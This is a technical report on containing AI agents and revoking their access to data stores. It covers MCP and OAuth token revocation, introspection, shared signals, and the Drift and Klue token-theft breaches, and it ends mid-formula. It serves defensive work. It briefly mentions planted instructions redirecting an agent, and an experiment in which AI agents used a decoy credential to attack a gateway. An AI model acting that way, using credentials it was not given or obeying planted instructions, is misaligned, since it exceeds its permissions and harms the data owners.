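# Containing AI agents and revoking their access to data stores

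## How an AI agent reaches data, and what remains when access is withdrawn

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model takes a goal stated in ordinary language, chooses the steps towards it and carries them out through other software. Most useful work involves reading material such as customer records, contracts and email. Data stores are the databases, document stores, mailboxes and business applications that hold this material. A company that gives an agent access to its data stores will eventually want to withdraw that access, because the task is over or because the agent has misbehaved or come under someone else's control. Containment means restricting some or all of an agent's access or activity in response to a perceived risk. Revocation is narrower and means withdrawing a permission or credential that someone validly granted.

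Even when containment or revocation goes as planned, a good deal can remain. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that a helper agent can keep working after the agent that started it has changed its plan, and that a stored result can outlast access to its source. Both can happen because of the route a request takes.

### From the user to the data store

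Suppose a company runs a customer-support agent with access to a sales database and a store of contracts and correspondence. An employee asks it to find out why a customer paid twice. The language model cannot open either store by itself. The application around it supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes, and the model outputs a structured call to one of them. The application then runs the call and returns the result, which may influence the model's next call. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, insist that the model's output is only a proposal and that another component must decide whether to allow it.

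Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The application that the employee sees creates one client for each tool server, a program that offers a tool such as "search orders" and talks to the database behind it. Each call is a short text message. A sample in the announcement of the July 2026 version, from Model Context Protocol (2026), names a tool called "search" and passes it the argument "otters". That version also abolished sessions, so each request is sent independently and can reach any copy of the server. Because there is no longer a protocol-level session to close, an operator who wants to stop the reads has to get the requests refused wherever they arrive.

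Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how a client obtains a credential for a server that checks its callers. The client first sends a request without a credential, and the server refuses it and points the client to an authorization server, which issues credentials. The user approves the request there in a browser. The authorization server then gives the client an access token, a digital credential that a program presents to a data store to show what it may do, usually for a limited time. It may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the client can use to get new access tokens without asking the user again. Refresh tokens suit agents, which can keep operating long after the user's first request, as Tabata (2026) observes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*. Once it has an access token, the client must send it with every request to the original server,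 which must check that the token is valid and meant for that server.

The sales database is behind the tool server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a tool server must not pass the client's token to the service behind it. It uses a separate token, issued by that service's own authorization server. This sensibly keeps a token from working on services it was never meant for, but it also means that the employee's one question requires two credentials. Cancelling the client's token does not by itself cancel the tool server's.

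MCP makes authorization optional. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) cites a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live remote tool servers in which 40.55% exposed their tools with no authentication. An operator cannot cut off an agent's access to such a server by revoking a credential, because the server doesn't require one.

### Who may read what

The basic vocabulary of access control is much older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, describes a wall around each protected object, with a door and a guard who admits visitors only if something they possess matches something he knows. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that requester may perform the requested action. The support agent can prove its identity and still not be authorized to access the payroll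 files.

A system can control access with an access-control list, which is kept with the object and names the people and programs that may use it. It can also accept a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants a specific right to use it. An owner can revoke access by removing a name from a list they control, but a capability is already held by someone else. The access tokens in MCP pose the same problem because they are "bearer" tokens, meaning that whoever holds one can use it.

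In any scheme, the component that allows or refuses each request to a data store is the enforcement point. For the support agent, the tool server is one, and the database may be another. Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles apply directly to containment. Least privilege means that a program should run with the smallest set of permissions its job requires. Complete mediation means that every request passes through an enforcement point, with no other route to the data. On complete mediation, they warned designers to be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because somebody then has to update the remembered results whenever authority changes. If a cached approval is not updated after an agent's access is revoked, the agent can keep reading the data.

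Least privilege is hard to apply to agents because an agent's needs depend on a plan it hasn't made when the company grants permissions. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service. Both plans produce the report, but only the second discloses the records to another party. If the company grants enough permissions for every plan the agent might choose, it has more permissions to withdraw later.

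A user or agent can also delegate, passing some of its authority to another agent or program. The employee delegates to the support agent, which may in turn start a sub-agent to go through the contracts. Ideally the authority shrinks at each handover, so that a sub-agent asked to summarise documents cannot also edit them. But Surapani and colleagues note that each handover compresses or drops some of the context, and that the credential that reaches the data store may identify the running program but not the user. Sub-agents can also have their own memories and credentials, they add. An operator who searches the database's records for the support agent's name may therefore miss reads that a sub-agent made on that agent's behalf.

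### Checking a right while it is in use

Most access control makes its decision at the door. Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, published in 2004, objected that access then continues for some time without any further check. Their alternative, usage control, goes on testing a right for as long as someone is using it. For a subject *s* (the user or program), an object *o* and a right *r*, they write the conventional check as

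$$allowed(s,o,r) \Rightarrow preA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)$$

Here *ATT* stands for attributes, such as a user's role or a file's classification, and *preA* is a test that the system runs before access begins. The arrow runs from "allowed" to the test because passing the test is necessary but may not be sufficient; other rules can still apply. The ongoing check is

$$stopped(s,o,r) \Leftarrow \neg onA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)$$

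If the ongoing test *onA* fails at any point, the system stops the use.

One of Park and Sandhu's examples is an object that allows ten simultaneous users. When an eleventh arrives, the system admits them and ends the session of whoever started earliest. That person has done nothing wrong and has the same identity and role as before, but loses access because the number of users has changed. The model can also test obligations, which are things a user must do before or during the use, and conditions, which are facts about the surroundings such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack. Whoever builds the system chooses how often the checks run, and this determines how long an unwanted use can last. In 2004 Park and Sandhu wrote that systems rarely implemented ongoing checks of revocation status.

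Repeated checks suit agents better than a single check at the start. A single check is reasonable for conventional software, because the code largely determines which requests will follow. An agent composes its requests as it runs, partly from material it has just read, which may contain planted instructions. The grounds for trusting the agent can also lapse during the run. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent whose order is approved and then waits in a queue. Before a worker program submits the order, new evidence leads the system to cut the agent's trading limit. If the worker relies on the old approval, it will execute a trade that the agent no longer has authority to make, even though nobody has edited the policy and the agent itself may be unchanged.

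Wei and Xiong call usage control the closest ancestor of their own access model for agents, but argue that it lacked a subject that chooses its own operations and effects that take place in other people's systems. Park and Sandhu's examples of usage control are also mostly long uses, such as playing a piece of music. Reading a database record takes a fraction of a second, so by the time a check fails, the read has usually finished. For an agent, the use to monitor is the whole task, which may consist of thousands of short reads, and the check has to be repeated between them.

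Checking access continuously also doesn't settle what to do when a check fails. Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem for a file whose owner withdraws it while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the file turns out to be sensitive, but cutting the user off at once may seriously damage their work.

### What "revoking access" can mean

People who ask to revoke an agent's access may want any of four things, and a measure that achieves one may do nothing to achieve the others.

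Whoever withdraws an agent's access may want to prevent new reads. Access control was built for this, and it succeeds if the data store refuses the agent's next request, whatever route the request takes. The exposure window is the time between the first unwanted read and the data store's refusal of further reads.

People who revoke an agent's access may also want to stop the work it has already started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists what can outlive a stopped agent: remote sub-tasks, queued messages, scheduled jobs, and operations that an outside service has prepared but not completed. A successful reply to a "cancel" command shows only that some endpoint accepted or attempted the cancellation. Revoking the token used to start the work may not help either, because a service that has accepted a job may never check that token again.

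People who withdraw an agent's access to data may also want it to keep no copies. But revocation "cannot unsend delivered information", according to Wei and Xiong, who class recalling it as physically impossible. Copies can include derived data, which is anything produced from the original data that still carries its information, such as a summary, a cached answer or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning and lets software search for similar texts). Some derived data ends up in agent memory, the storage outside the model's weights where an agent keeps facts and summaries between sessions. Marking a fact there as withdrawn may have little effect. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five memory systems and found that none enforced such a mark by default.

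Finally, they may accept that a copy exists but want it used only for the approved purpose. Saltzer and Schroeder called this "putting strings on information". In their example, a tax adviser needs a client's income figures but must not pass them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Few computer systems could enforce such a restriction in 1975, and their mechanisms were incomplete. One of these systems, ADEPT, gave each output file the highest secrecy classification of any of its inputs. Usage control also aimed at this problem, but controlling data after delivery requires a trustworthy monitor on the recipient's machine, and Park and Sandhu left the design of that monitor out of their paper. Without such a monitor, the restriction depends on contracts, law and the recipient's good faith.

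### The support agent at 10:01

The support agent reads 1,200 records a minute from the sales database and the document store combined. One morning its queries stop matching any open support case. At 10:00 an operator contains it by halting its main process, but seven things remain a minute later.

| Still there at 10:01 | What it is | Aim it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpired access token | The credential that went with each of the agent's reads | No new reads |
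| Refresh token | A credential that obtains further access tokens | No new reads |
| Sub-agent with its own credential | A helper that the agent started to search the contracts | No new reads |
| Queued export | A job that will send a batch of customer records to another application | No further effects |
| Memory summary | A few sentences about a customer's dispute, saved for later sessions | No retained copies |
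| Search index entry | Text from a contract, stored so that a search can find it | No retained copies |
| Log line | A record that the agent opened a particular customer's file | No reuse beyond the purpose |

Halting the process did not revoke the credentials. According to the MCP security rules, attackers can find tokens in a client's storage and in a server's caches and logs. Someone with a copy of the agent's token, reading at the agent's old speed, would read another 1,200 records by 10:01 and could continue for as long as the data store accepts the token. The refresh token can be used to obtain a replacement and extend that time. The sub-agent is harder to classify. It is also in the middle of a job, so it could be grouped with the export, but it is urgent because its credential opens records that nobody has yet read.

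The export may no longer need a credential. If the job collected its rows at 9:59, the batch would still go out even if both data stores refused every request from 10:00 onwards.

The memory summary and the index entry both carry information out of the original stores, but different people can reach them. The agent, or a replacement that shares its memory, retrieves the summary when it next deals with that customer. The index entry may appear in the results of anyone whose search matches the text, including employees who have never used the agent.

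The log line is the one item the operator needs to keep, because it helps show whose records the agent opened during the exposure window. It may also contain a customer's name or the text of a query. Park and Sandhu treated a usage log as a "derivative object", created when a person exercises a right over an original, and held that it needs its own controls. Investigators can use the log to work out which customers to warn. A sales team could search the same log for a different purpose, such as finding contact details, and changing the agent's credentials would not stop them.

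## Stolen access tokens: the Salesloft Drift and Klue breaches

In August 2025 attackers used stolen bearer tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent made by the sales-software company Salesloft. Businesses put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors, and many connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support cases. The connection used OAuth, a standard that lets one application use an account in another without learning its password. Salesloft held the access and refresh tokens for its customers' connections, so one theft opened many companies' data. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). The attackers could send the tokens to Salesforce from their own machines, so they did not need to trick the chatbot.

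### From a code repository to the support cases

The intrusion began months before anyone lost customer data. According to notices in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code, from March to June 2025. The intruder downloaded code and added a guest user, then entered the part of Amazon Web Services (AWS) where Drift ran and took the tokens from it.

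The known thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 to 18 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, reports that the attackers exported large volumes of data from many companies and then searched it for passwords and keys.

Cloudflare (2025), which runs network and security services for websites, reconstructed what the attackers did in its Salesforce account. They first logged in at 22:14 UTC on 12 August and listed the kinds of record the account held. The next evening they ran a broad query that returned customer data from support cases. They spent hours on 14 August counting records, studying how support staff handled cases and looking up how many requests Salesforce would accept. After almost two days of inactivity, they returned on 16 August to count the cases again. At 11:11:56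 on 17 August they started a bulk export, which copied the text of the support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. Shortly afterwards they deleted the export job to hide it, but Cloudflare was able to trace the theft from the remaining logs.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, three days after the bulk export. By then, Cloudflare had been exposed for more than a week. Salesloft posted a notice that day, but the two companies did not tell Cloudflare that it was a victim until 23 August. Cloudflare told its customers on 2 September, sixteen days after the export. Elastic (2025), a search-software company, received no notice. It investigated because it knew it used Drift, and found that the attackers might have had access to one of its email accounts.

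### Who could cut off what

The revocation on 20 August covered only Drift's connection to Salesforce. The attackers had also used tokens from a separate feature, Drift Email, to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Salesloft at first believed that customers without the Salesforce connection were safe. Larsen and colleagues confirmed the Google Workspace access on 28 August, nineteen days after it happened, and Google then revoked the Drift Email tokens.

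Salesforce disabled the Drift connection for every customer at 04:09 UTC on 28 August, according to its *Security Advisory* (2025). By then, several parties had withdrawn some form of access, each with a different scope.

| Who acted | Date in 2025 | What they withdrew | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft and Salesforce | 20 August | Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce | Tokens and keys for other services; customers' ability to reconnect |
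| Cloudflare | By 25 August | Drift's user account, client ID and secrets in its own Salesforce account | Data already exported |
| Google | 28 August | Affected users' Drift Email tokens, and Drift's link to Google Workspace | Drift's links to other services |
| Salesforce | 28 August | Drift's connection for all customers, then those of all Salesloft apps | Customer data that Salesloft had already synchronized |
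| Customers using API keys | No common date | Keys they had given Drift for other applications | Any key that a customer overlooked |
| Salesloft | 5 September | Drift itself, which it took offline | Data already exported |

An API key is a fixed secret that a customer creates in one application and gives to another. Salesloft could not cancel these keys, so it asked customers to cancel them in the applications that had issued them. Customers could also invalidate Drift's OAuth tokens themselves. Workday (2025), for example, disconnected the app and invalidated its tokens after learning of the problem on 23 August.

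Disabling an integration across a whole platform stops customers from issuing it new tokens, which revoking its existing tokens does not do. This mattered because Salesloft's first notice asked administrators to log in and reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Customers who did so promptly gave new tokens to a system that nobody had yet shown to be clean. Mandiant, Google's security firm, later dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. Salesforce disabled the integration eight days after the first revocation, which prevented further reconnections.

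The wider shutdown also disrupted Salesloft's main sales product, where Salesloft reported no sign of malicious activity. Until 7 September, sales staff could not import records from Salesforce or log their activity there. Salesloft's other AI agents, which research accounts and personalize emails, kept running on customer data they had synchronized before the disconnection. This was useful because nobody suspected those agents of wrongdoing. But if an operator had needed to stop an agent from using Salesforce data, the disconnection would have blocked only new records, and the agent could have kept using the data it already had.

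### Secrets inside the stolen records

People sometimes paste a password or a key into a support ticket. Revoking Drift's tokens does not stop that password or key from working on the service that issued it. Larsen and colleagues saw the attackers look for AWS access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. Salesforce stored the text containing these secrets but had no authority to cancel them.

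Cloudflare wrote its own tools to search the stolen text and found 104 API tokens that it had issued to customers. It replaced them between 26 and 29 August and found no suspicious activity connected with them. By then, the attackers had held the tokens for at least nine days after the bulk export, and the revocation of 20 August did not shorten that time. Cloudflare could replace only the tokens it had issued, so it urged customers to change every other credential they had sent to its support staff.

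The attackers were prepared to use what they found. On 9 August, before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, they tested an API token belonging to a Cloudflare customer. The token was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where they got it, but says they may have found it in another Drift customer's data.

### The Klue breach of June 2026

Ten months later another group attacked Klue, which gathers information about competitors for its clients' sales teams. Klue's Battlecards app used the same kinds of token as Drift to connect to clients' Salesforce accounts. Such a token gives the same access to a data store whether a chatbot or a conventional program uses it.

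On 11 June 2026 an attacker used a compromised GitHub access token to add code to Klue's integration service, according to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026). The code collected customers' access and refresh tokens. CrowdStrike, the security firm Klue hired, could not establish how the attacker got the GitHub token. Huntress (2026), a security company among the victims, traced the initial entry to a credential that Klue had created for a prototype integration and left active after abandoning the project. BetaKit reported that the credential dated from a limited pilot in 2022. It isn't clear whether these accounts describe one credential or two.

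Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) puts the earliest activity at 12:56 UTC on 11 June. The attackers took data over about 24 hours. The security firm ReliaQuest found a burst of nearly 1,000 queries in 15 minutes and periods of extraction lasting more than six hours, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Firms Impacted by Klue Supply Chain Attack*.

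Salesforce alerted Klue on 12 June. Klue says that it shut down the affected servers, disabled the GitHub tokens and replaced its OAuth credentials that morning, although Datadog dates the revocation for all customers to 13 June. Klue also disabled its integrations with nine services. Gong, which stores recordings of sales calls, says in *Klue Security Incident* (2026) that it deactivated every token linked to Klue and blocked all requests from Klue's clients. Salesforce disabled the Battlecards connection for all customers on 17 June, according to its *Security Advisory* (2026).

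More than a dozen organizations confirmed that the breach had affected them, according to a *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, the US brokerage regulator. They included Jamf, OneTrust, Snyk, Tanium and BeyondTrust. Huntress lost business contacts, price quotes and sales staff's notes on possible deals. Recorded Future (2026) reported losing client names and email addresses, and possibly some contract information. LastPass lost contact details and support case data. Gong found that the attackers may have read the names, job titles and email addresses of some customers' staff, but no call recordings or transcripts.

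On 16 June some Huntress employees received emails with the subject line "top secret email", giving them 48 hours to reply. Six days later the attackers, who called themselves Icarus, published Huntress's data. By 24 June a second group was claiming to have data from the breach and threatening to release more, though Huntress had not verified the claim. The stolen tokens had been revoked by then, but that could not prevent the release of data already copied.

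The response to the Klue breach was much quicker than the response to Drift. Twelve days passed between the first known Drift thefts and the revocation of the Salesforce tokens, but Klue and Salesforce needed only a day or two. The Klue attackers also moved faster, finishing in about a day, whereas the Drift attackers explored Cloudflare's account for more than four days before exporting data in bulk.

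Victims still had trouble finding out whether the attackers had reached their data. LastPass learned of the incident on 12 June, but the general alert that Huntress received the next day did not identify the customers whose data the attackers had reached. Huntress had to obtain query logs from Salesforce and Gong to find out. ControlUp, another Klue customer, learned only on 26 June that the attackers had reached its Salesforce data, according to its *Klue Third-Party Cybersecurity Incident* (2026).

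### Were long-lived tokens to blame?

The timings suggest that token lifetime was a secondary cause, though limiting it is still a sensible precaution. After the Drift breach, Cloudflare recommended replacing credentials on a regular schedule, and Larsen and colleagues advised customers to set time limits on Salesforce sessions.

If each access token had expired after an hour, Cloudflare's attackers could still have run their bulk export seventeen times before the token stopped working, then renewed it with a stolen refresh token. In the Klue breach, Datadog saw the attackers use refresh tokens in only a subset of the affected accounts, which suggests that they got what they wanted from the others without renewing access tokens. Shorter lifetimes for refresh tokens might have interrupted the Drift attackers, who returned to Cloudflare's account over five days. Shorter lifetimes would have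 been less effective against the code inside Klue's integration service, which could presumably have collected each new token as it arrived.

The best evidence against long lifetimes comes from a different credential, one from a 2022 pilot that Klue reportedly left working for about four years after the company stopped needing it. That credential would have kept working even if customers had renewed their own tokens every hour. Klue has since banned the type of GitHub token that the attacker used and moved some of its systems to credentials that expire automatically.

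Excessive scope better explains how much each victim lost. Huntress concluded that the attackers had exported everything they could reach, including files from a payment integration that Huntress had installed but never used. Losses were smaller where permissions were narrower. Some of the Klue attackers' queries failed because the account they used had no permission to read a particular table. The Drift Email tokens gave access only to mailboxes that customers had specifically connected to Drift. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact the company, and it's hard to see why this required permission to export the text of its support cases in bulk.

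One intrusion reached hundreds of companies because the vendor kept all of its customers' tokens together, not because of the tokens' scope. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained why it stored the tokens in its cloud environment. Better storage would make such a theft harder but could not fully prevent it, because a service that reads data on a customer's behalf needs the token in usable form at some point. Klue's attacker put the code that collected tokens inside the service that used them.

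Restricting where a token works may be more effective. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published set of internet addresses. The attacker's logins to Cloudflare's Salesforce account came from machines hosted at AWS and DigitalOcean, and Larsen and colleagues traced much of the other activity to Tor, a network that hides a user's location. If that account had accepted Drift's token only from Drift's addresses, it would have refused those logins. The same rule might have helped less in the Klue breach, since Klue says the activity Salesforce noticed came from Klue's own integration service.

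Late detection clearly made the Drift breach worse. Anyone investigating the first strange login to Cloudflare's account would have had more than four days to prevent the bulk export. Salesforce noticed the Klue attack within about a day, but the attackers still took the data. Datadog found that failed requests had spiked before then, alongside the successful ones, because the attackers were asking for tables that were too large or closed to them. But a person could hardly have read an alert about such a spike and responded within the three minutes that Cloudflare's export took. To stop thefts that fast, the data store itself would have to pause or slow the reads. Salesforce did limit each of the Klue attackers' requests to 2,000 records, but they kept asking for the next batch.

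### Changes to connected apps

Since the summer of 2025, Salesforce has tightened its rules for connected apps, its term for outside programs that use its data. Salesforce's *Get Ready* (2025) explained that from early September, Salesforce would block most users from using a connected app that their company had not installed. Salesforce announced the change on 18 August, two days before Drift's tokens were revoked, according to Salesforce Ben's *Salesforce Hardens Connected Apps Security Amid Social Engineering Attacks*, so the Drift breach was not the reason for it. The new rule would not have stopped either breach, because customers had installed both Drift and Battlecards, and the rule did not apply to installed apps.

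In its guidance for the change, Salesforce also told administrators to review their apps and block any they did not trust. Blocking an app immediately ends all of its active sessions and prevents new connections, so a single customer can cut off an app for itself, as Salesforce did for all customers on 28 August. Huntress advised Klue's other customers to end active sessions as well as revoke the integration.

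Since its Spring 2026 release, Salesforce has required developers to go through its support staff to create new connected apps. Salesforce's *Connected Apps* documentation recommends a newer type, the external client app, instead. The restriction applies to new apps, but the Klue attackers used an existing one. Clari, which now shares a trust page with Salesloft, has published a list of its IP addresses so that customers can have Salesforce refuse connections from any others.

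## Revoking a token: OAuth, short lifetimes and shared signals

After an operator revokes an agent's access token, the data store may go on accepting it for less than a second or for an hour. The delay depends on how the data store checks tokens, which somebody usually settled long before the incident. It is also only one part of the exposure window, which is the sum of three times:

$$T_{exposure} = T_{detect} + T_{decide} + T_{refuse}$$

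*T*<sub>detect</sub> runs from the first unwanted read until a person or a monitoring program notices it. *T*<sub>decide</sub> runs from then until someone orders the revocation, and *T*<sub>refuse</sub> runs from the order until the data store starts refusing the agent's requests. In the Drift breach, detection and decision took more than a week at Cloudflare, so a faster refusal would have made little difference.

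Automation can greatly shorten detection and decision. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents attacked a gateway that served a decoy credential as bait. The gateway revoked three agents' access the first time each used the decoy, 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving it, and refused their 58 later requests. The decision took almost no time because no person was involved. In another run, however, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key found the decoy, used it instead and lost its access.

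Errors like that are a reason to have a person confirm each revocation, which lengthens *T*<sub>decide</sub>. Surapani and colleagues list many grounds for revoking an agent, including a changed prompt or model, a poisoned memory and an abnormal pattern of calls. Several of these will sometimes be harmless. They also recommend recording an agent as registered, active, suspended or retired, so that operators don't confuse revoking an agent with deleting it and its audit records. Suspension should make a quick decision easier, since the operator can reverse it after a false alarm.

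### What the OAuth standard requires

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes how a client cancels a token it no longer needs. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) issued it as RFC 7009, a Proposed Standard. The client sends the token and its own credentials to a revocation address at the authorization server. The server refuses the request if the credentials are invalid or if it did not issue the token to that client. Otherwise, it invalidates the token immediately and returns the success code 200.

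A server that follows the standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens. It should also be able to revoke access tokens, but the standard lets it leave that feature out. When a client revokes a refresh token, a server that can revoke access tokens should also revoke every access token from the same grant. When a client revokes an access token, the server may also revoke the matching refresh token but doesn't have to. Revoking the refresh token is therefore more important, because an operator who revokes only the support agent's access token may find that the agent has obtained a new one a second later.

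A success code of 200 does not prove that the token was revoked. The server also returns 200 when the client submits an invalid token, because the client could do nothing useful with an error and the token is already unusable. A containment script that sends a truncated copy of the token would therefore get the same reply as one that sends the right token. Even after a successful revocation, Lodderstedt and colleagues allow for a "propagation delay" in which some servers have registered the change and others have not. If the server returns 503 (temporarily unavailable), the client must assume that the token still exists.

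The procedure is also open only to the client that received the token. Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote the standard for people who log out or uninstall an application, and they state that it does not in general try to counter token theft. The support agent's operator can use the procedure if it controls the client. The owner of the sales database may be the one to notice the strange queries, but cannot use this procedure and needs another.

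### Tokens that a data store checks by itself

Revoking a token changes the authorization server's records, but a data store may never check them. Some access tokens are handles, strings the data store must look up at the authorization server. Others are self-contained and typically include the issuer's name, the intended data store, the permissions granted and an expiry time, all digitally signed by the issuer. The data store verifies the signature with a public key it already has, compares the expiry time with its own clock and returns the requested data.

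The data store checks the token's signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, so revoking the token doesn't change the result. The data store will accept the token until it expires unless someone has built a separate channel for reporting revocations. In 2013 no standard for such a channel existed. Designers accept this weakness because local checking saves a network request on every read and keeps the data store working when the issuer is down.

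Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest short-lived access tokens as one remedy. The client uses a refresh token to get a new access token every few minutes. Once the operator revokes the refresh token, the client cannot get another access token, and the last one soon expires.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, 2015), also a Proposed Standard, specifies the other main remedy. The data store sends each token it receives to the issuer's introspection address and identifies itself, so that strangers cannot use the address to test guessed tokens. The issuer replies with a field called "active", which is true or false. The reply may also include an active token's permissions, client, user and expiry time, but for a revoked token it should add nothing, not even the reason. Introspection works with self-contained tokens as well as handles, so a company could add it for its most sensitive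 records without replacing its tokens.

A data store may cache the issuer's reply and reuse it for a while, which reintroduces the danger Saltzer and Schroeder described of relying on the remembered results of earlier checks. Richer forbids caching a reply past the token's expiry but otherwise leaves the duration to the designer. He also notes that highly sensitive systems can do without a cache.

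### How many more records the support agent can read

The support agent reads 20 records a second. Suppose its operator revokes its access at 10:00 and the issuer immediately stops renewing its tokens. If the data store checks a self-contained token that has 45 minutes left, the agent can still read 45 × 60 × 20 = 54,000 records. With five-minute tokens, the limit is 5 × 60 × 20 = 6,000, which the agent reaches only if it renewed just before 10:00. If the revocation comes at a random point in the token's life, the average is 3,000. With introspection and a 30-second cache, the limit is 30 × 20 = 600.

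The table gives the limits and their price for one agent with one token and one data store.

| How the data store checks | Longest delay | Most further reads | Requests to the issuer per hour | If the issuer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained one-hour token, 45 minutes left | 45 minutes | 54,000 | 1 | Reads continue until the token expires |
| Self-contained five-minute token | 5 minutes | 6,000 | 12 | Reads stop within 5 minutes |
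| Introspection, cached for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 600 | 120 | Within 30 seconds the data store must refuse or guess |
| Introspection on every read | Close to zero | Those already in progress | 72,000 | The data store must refuse or guess at once |

Checking the token with the issuer on every read can slow an agent noticeably. An agent that reads 20 records a second, one after another, spends 50 milliseconds on each. If each check adds another 50 milliseconds, the agent's speed falls by half. The issuer's load also grows with the number of agents. A thousand agents, each reading 20 records a second, would send it 20,000 queries a second, or about 33 if the result for each token were cached for 30 seconds.

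The hardest choice is what a data store should do when it gets no reply from the issuer. If it allows the read, an attacker who can block the connection can keep reading after a revocation. If it refuses, an outage at the issuer stops every legitimate agent. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, modelled both policies for 1,000 gateways, the enforcement points between agents and their tools, with a fifth of the gateways disconnected from the operator. Checking every request took 600 messages per gateway under either policy, and refusing requests when no reply came reduced legitimate availability by a fifth. A design that sent out revocations and repaired the missed ones needed about eight messages per gateway and lost no availability.

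On these figures, five-minute tokens look like the best tradeoff for most data stores, because they prevent almost nine-tenths of the possible reads with twelve requests an hour. Introspection makes sense where losing even 6,000 records would be serious. Neither can stop an export that has already collected its rows and no longer uses the token.

### Sending the news to the data store

Even if a data store validates tokens locally, another system can promptly notify it that a token has been revoked. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, publishes the Shared Signals Framework for such messages. A transmitter, such as the identity provider where employees log in, signs a short notice about a security event. Receivers, such as business applications, get the notice by push, where the transmitter sends it, or by poll, where they fetch it at intervals. Polling every ten seconds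 can add as much as ten seconds to *T*<sub>refuse</sub>, enough time for the support agent to make 200 reads.

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines what the notices can contain and covers "human or robotic users". A "session revoked" notice identifies a session, or a combination of user, device and organization, and can include when and why the access ended. A "token claims change" notice gives new values for information in a token, such as the holder's role. An operator could use it to reduce an agent's permissions without cutting it off. A "risk level change" notice reports that the risk level of a user or device has changed to low, medium or high, and the receiver then has to apply its own policy.

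A notice can carry two timestamps, one for the event and one for the message, which let a receiver measure the delay between them. In a sample from Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, the timestamps are 168 seconds apart, though the values are only illustrative. At the support agent's speed, a delay that long would allow 3,360 more reads.

The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the framework and CAEP as final specifications that September and named Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters. Companies have not yet finished agreeing on which parts their products should support. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) is a draft list of minimum features, but a product can comply by supporting any one of three uses: session revocation, changed credentials or a device that breaks company rules. A company could therefore buy a compliant application that does not process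 session revocations. The working group decided on 15 September 2026 to revise the draft and restart its review (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026).

Tulshibagwale and colleagues require products to recognize users by an email address or by an identifier that the identity provider assigned. If the support agent works under an employee's account, a notice using either identifier will affect both the agent and the employee. The company can cut off the agent alone only if it has given the agent its own identity.

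*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) describes how a party other than the client, such as a security tool or an identity provider, can request the revocation of a user's tokens. It sends the authorization server the user's identifier and proof that it is authorized to make the request. The server must then revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and require a fresh login before it issues new ones. It should also invalidate the user's access tokens, but Parecki accepts that this may be impossible when they are self-contained. The method is poorly targeted for an agent that uses an employee's account, because the employee should expect to be logged out everywhere.

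The server answers with the code 204, which means that revocation has begun, but Parecki warns that it may finish later. A caller that needs to know when it finishes can receive a "session revoked" notice through the Shared Signals Framework, though servers don't have to offer this. The proposal has no formal standing. Parecki submitted it to the IETF as an individual, and the latest version expired in August 2026.

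### Credentials that lapse without a heartbeat

A revocation message works only if it reaches the data store. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) avoids the need for one by tying each sub-agent's credential to a signal from the parent agent that started it. In each ten-second interval, the parent signs a short message, the heartbeat, that contains the interval's number. To make a request, the sub-agent attaches a recent heartbeat and signs the combination with its own key. The data store verifies both signatures, confirms that the heartbeat comes from the right parent, and uses its own clock to reject any heartbeat more than three intervals old. It needs only a clock and the parent's public key, which it must have obtained beforehand.

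When the operator shuts down the parent, the heartbeats cease, and the sub-agents lose their access even if nobody can contact them or the data store. The delay has an upper limit:

$$T_{refuse} \leq W_{max} + \Delta h + \epsilon$$

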